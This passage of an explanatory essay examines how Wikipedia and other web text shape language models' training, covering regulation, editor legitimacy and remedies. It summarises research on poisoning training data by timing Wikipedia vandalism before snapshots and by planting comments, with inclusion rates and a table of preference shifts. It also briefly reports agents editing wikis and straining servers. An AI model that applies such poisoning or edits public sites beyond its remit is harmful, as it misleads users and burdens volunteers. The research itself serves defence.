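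If the judge accepted this argument, Wikipedia would be entitled to credit when a chatbot copies one of its articles into an answer, but not when the model had learned the same account in training. So the organisation best placed to speak for the editors isn't asking for control over how heavily Wikipedia is weighted in training. A win for the publishers could even increase Wikipedia's influence, since AI developers might replace newspapers they can't license with text that is already free to reuse.

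### What governments have asked for

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content. Under a template the European Commission issued in July 2025, companies list their main datasets and, for scraped text, the top 10% of web domains by amount of content. Small companies can list fewer domains. Companies don't have to report how many times the model trained on each source, so a summary could show that a model trained on wikipedia.org but not whether it trained on half the text once or all of it five times. The Commission's powers to enforce the rule were due to begin in August 2026, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025.

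In the United States, politicians have taken more interest in the editors. In August 2025, James Comer and Nancy Mace, two Republicans on the House Oversight Committee, opened an inquiry into organised efforts to bias Wikipedia's articles, particularly about Israel. Among other things, they asked the Wikimedia Foundation for records that could identify editors whom the Arbitration Committee had disciplined.

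Identifying these editors could help expose a coordinated campaign, but it could also make volunteers easier to punish for what they write, which is why many use pseudonyms. The New York Times reports that the Foundation is spending more on lobbying and expanding the team that protects volunteers from harassment, surveillance and retaliation. Wilmot wrote in December 2026 that Wikipedia's role in AI answers had energised its critics, and that the Trump administration had recently joined the governments attacking the site.

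A separate American rule, an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025, applies to the models themselves. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Under the neutrality principle, developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The White House budget office issued guidance for agencies in December 2025.

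The rule covers only what developers do "intentionally". A laboratory that wrote a political position into its principles would probably break it, but a laboratory whose model picked up a lean from a training mix chosen for mathematics scores didn't intend that lean. The order also lets companies meet the neutrality principle's transparency requirement by disclosing information such as a model's standing instructions and test results, so an agency might never learn how the company weighted its sources. Someone still has to decide what counts as neutral. When a government does, it also helps to govern the model's outlook, although a condition on federal purchases gives it far less control than Chinese authorities have over state media.

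### Influence by people nobody appointed

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and many other websites publish comments from strangers, so people can try to get text into training data without the approval of a site's regular contributors.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described a weakness in how AI developers obtain Wikipedia's text. Volunteers undo much vandalism within minutes, but training datasets use periodic copies of the site, which keep any vandalism present when an article is copied. The researchers estimated that someone who timed edits to land just before articles were copied could have affected 6.5% of English articles. Of the 35 other language editions they analysed, 22 were more exposed than the English one. Blocks and limits on rapid editing would probably have kept these numbers lower in practice.

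Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, and Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the problem before the paper came out. One defence is to delay releasing each copy of Wikipedia and apply the corrections trusted editors make in the meantime. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from about 50% to 90%.

This problem also complicates the claim that extra weight carries editors' norms into a model. Wikipedia's editors enforce its rules largely by correcting text after it is posted, so a copy of the site can include text that they rejected an hour later. Training on the copy repeatedly gives that text extra weight too.

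Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked beyond Wikipedia to public comments on ordinary websites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of a sample of web pages. They then simulated adding comments and ran the pages through the filters used for Olmo 3:

chance of inclusion = 3.4% with comments × 71.9% extracted × 5.5% kept ≈ 0.13%

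The researchers compare this with Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's data. The comparison overstates the power of comments because it counts documents rather than words, and the test comments averaged fewer than 40 words each. It also assumes that someone could post on every site with a comment section, though many have moderators or other protections. The researchers posted nothing on real websites.

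Researchers trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that included small amounts of text favouring one company over a rival. They then checked how often each model favoured that company.

| 1.3-billion-parameter model | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| No added text | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| Added text makes up 0.001% of tokens | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| Added text makes up 0.1% of tokens | 71.5% | 54.0% |

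*From Graf and colleagues.*

One token in 100,000 was enough to move the base model by 11 points, which is some evidence that a small source can matter on a narrow subject. But post-training removed most of the effect, even though it used only general chat and safety examples, and it removed proportionally more in the larger models than in the smallest ones. It is unclear whether this would hold for much larger models, or for political opinions instead of brand preferences.

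Graf and colleagues suggest that builders could remove comments, filter them separately from the rest of the page, or give less weight to sites where anyone can post without an account. These measures would make propaganda harder, but they would also remove many ordinary people's opinions. If the resident of the flooded town had complained about the wall in a comment under a newspaper article, the model would be trained on the article but not the complaint.

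AI systems may also be starting to edit the sites that future models learn from. The Wikimedia Foundation reported on October 5, 2026, that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited wikis and burdened its servers with millions of requests (Januschewsky, 2026, *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*). Agents are outside Wikipedia's system of reputation and elections, so the ways editors usually hold each other accountable may not work on them.

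### Is the editors' influence legitimate?

Critics say a small, unrepresentative group has power over people who never agreed to it. Four in five active Wikipedia editors are men. Only 120 editors took part in the discussion that led Wikipedia to rate the Anti-Defamation League generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. That decision can affect every article on the subject and any model trained on those articles. Most people who use those models don't know the discussion took place and wouldn't know where to object.

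Wikipedia's defenders reply that few institutions with comparable influence are so open. Wikipedia publishes its rules, its editors' discussions and nearly every version of every article. Anyone can join a discussion, and even a co-founder can't overrule the result. Outsiders can't look up who at a closed AI laboratory decided how much weight to give Wikipedia, or why.

They disagree partly about how open Wikipedia is in practice. Long debates like the one over Gaza suggest that the editors do good work, but they also give people with jobs and children less of a say. Public rules can also fail, as they did when a few administrators took control of the Croatian edition.

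The group of people who edit Wikipedia could also shrink. ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ's *Τα «σκοτεινά κοινά»* (2026), an article on a Greek open-technology site, summarises a study by Open Future and Wikimedia CH of how Wikipedia finds new contributors. Search engines send people to the articles, and a small share of those readers become editors or donors. The study argues that this cycle is breaking, and that control over how people produce and check knowledge is at stake. If chatbots answer questions that used to bring readers to Wikipedia, the models could come to depend on fewer and fewer editors.

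The defenders have the better argument about the text, because a reader who thinks an article is unfair can find out who wrote the disputed sentence and which source they used, and can try to change it. But the editors never decided that their articles should count five times in training, or serve as a classifier's example of good writing, and there is no talk page where anyone could challenge those choices. The complaint about unaccountable power therefore applies more strongly to the laboratories than to the editors. How serious it is depends on how much the extra weight changes a model's views, which nobody has measured directly.

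### Possible remedies

A laboratory could publish how many times it trains on each source, the examples behind its quality classifier, the tests it used to choose the mix, and the origin of any rewritten text. This would take little work, because the data team already has the information, and Olmo 3's builders have published most of it. Outsiders could then test claims about influence instead of guessing. The main objections are that competitors could copy the recipe and that propagandists could use it to choose their targets. Graf and colleagues raise the second concern but say that nobody has measured how much the extra information would help propagandists. A laboratory could reduce that risk by publishing the number of passes over each source and its share of the mix without releasing the filters.

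Balancing the number of left- and right-leaning sources is fairly easy. Ceron and colleagues counted about 1.8 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one in Olmo 3's pretraining mix. Training on the right-leaning ones 1.8 times would roughly equalise the two, which is well within the amount of repetition that models tolerate. Deciding which documents belong in each group is harder. Their labelling method missed many political articles, and a centrist in Denmark might sort them differently from a centrist in Texas. Equal numbers also don't guarantee fairness. If an inquiry found that the town's flood wall had been sound, giving the two explanations equal space would make the model less accurate.

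The experiment in which about 1,000 American adults chose principles shows that a laboratory can let the public help write an assistant's rules. This makes the choice more representative, at least of Americans, and produces a document people can read. Public input works less well for pretraining, since few people have a view on how many times a model should train on an encyclopedia. They could more easily help write tests. A panel from several countries could draft questions about how a good answer should handle a disputed subject, and the data team could include them when choosing the mix. For these questions to noticeably affect the choice alongside the 52 other tests in the average, the team would have to give them extra weight or set a minimum score for them.

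A company can also write its own reference work, as xAI did with Grokipedia. One owner is then clearly responsible for the whole text, and model builders have an alternative to Wikipedia. When researchers trained models on Grokipedia's articles, the models' preference for left-wing arguments disappeared, so replacing a source can change a model's outlook. But a replacement gives a single owner the power that critics dislike Wikipedia's editors having, and other people have fewer ways to object. The language model that writes Grokipedia also presumably learned much of what it knows from Wikipedia, so some of the editors' choices may remain in the new text.
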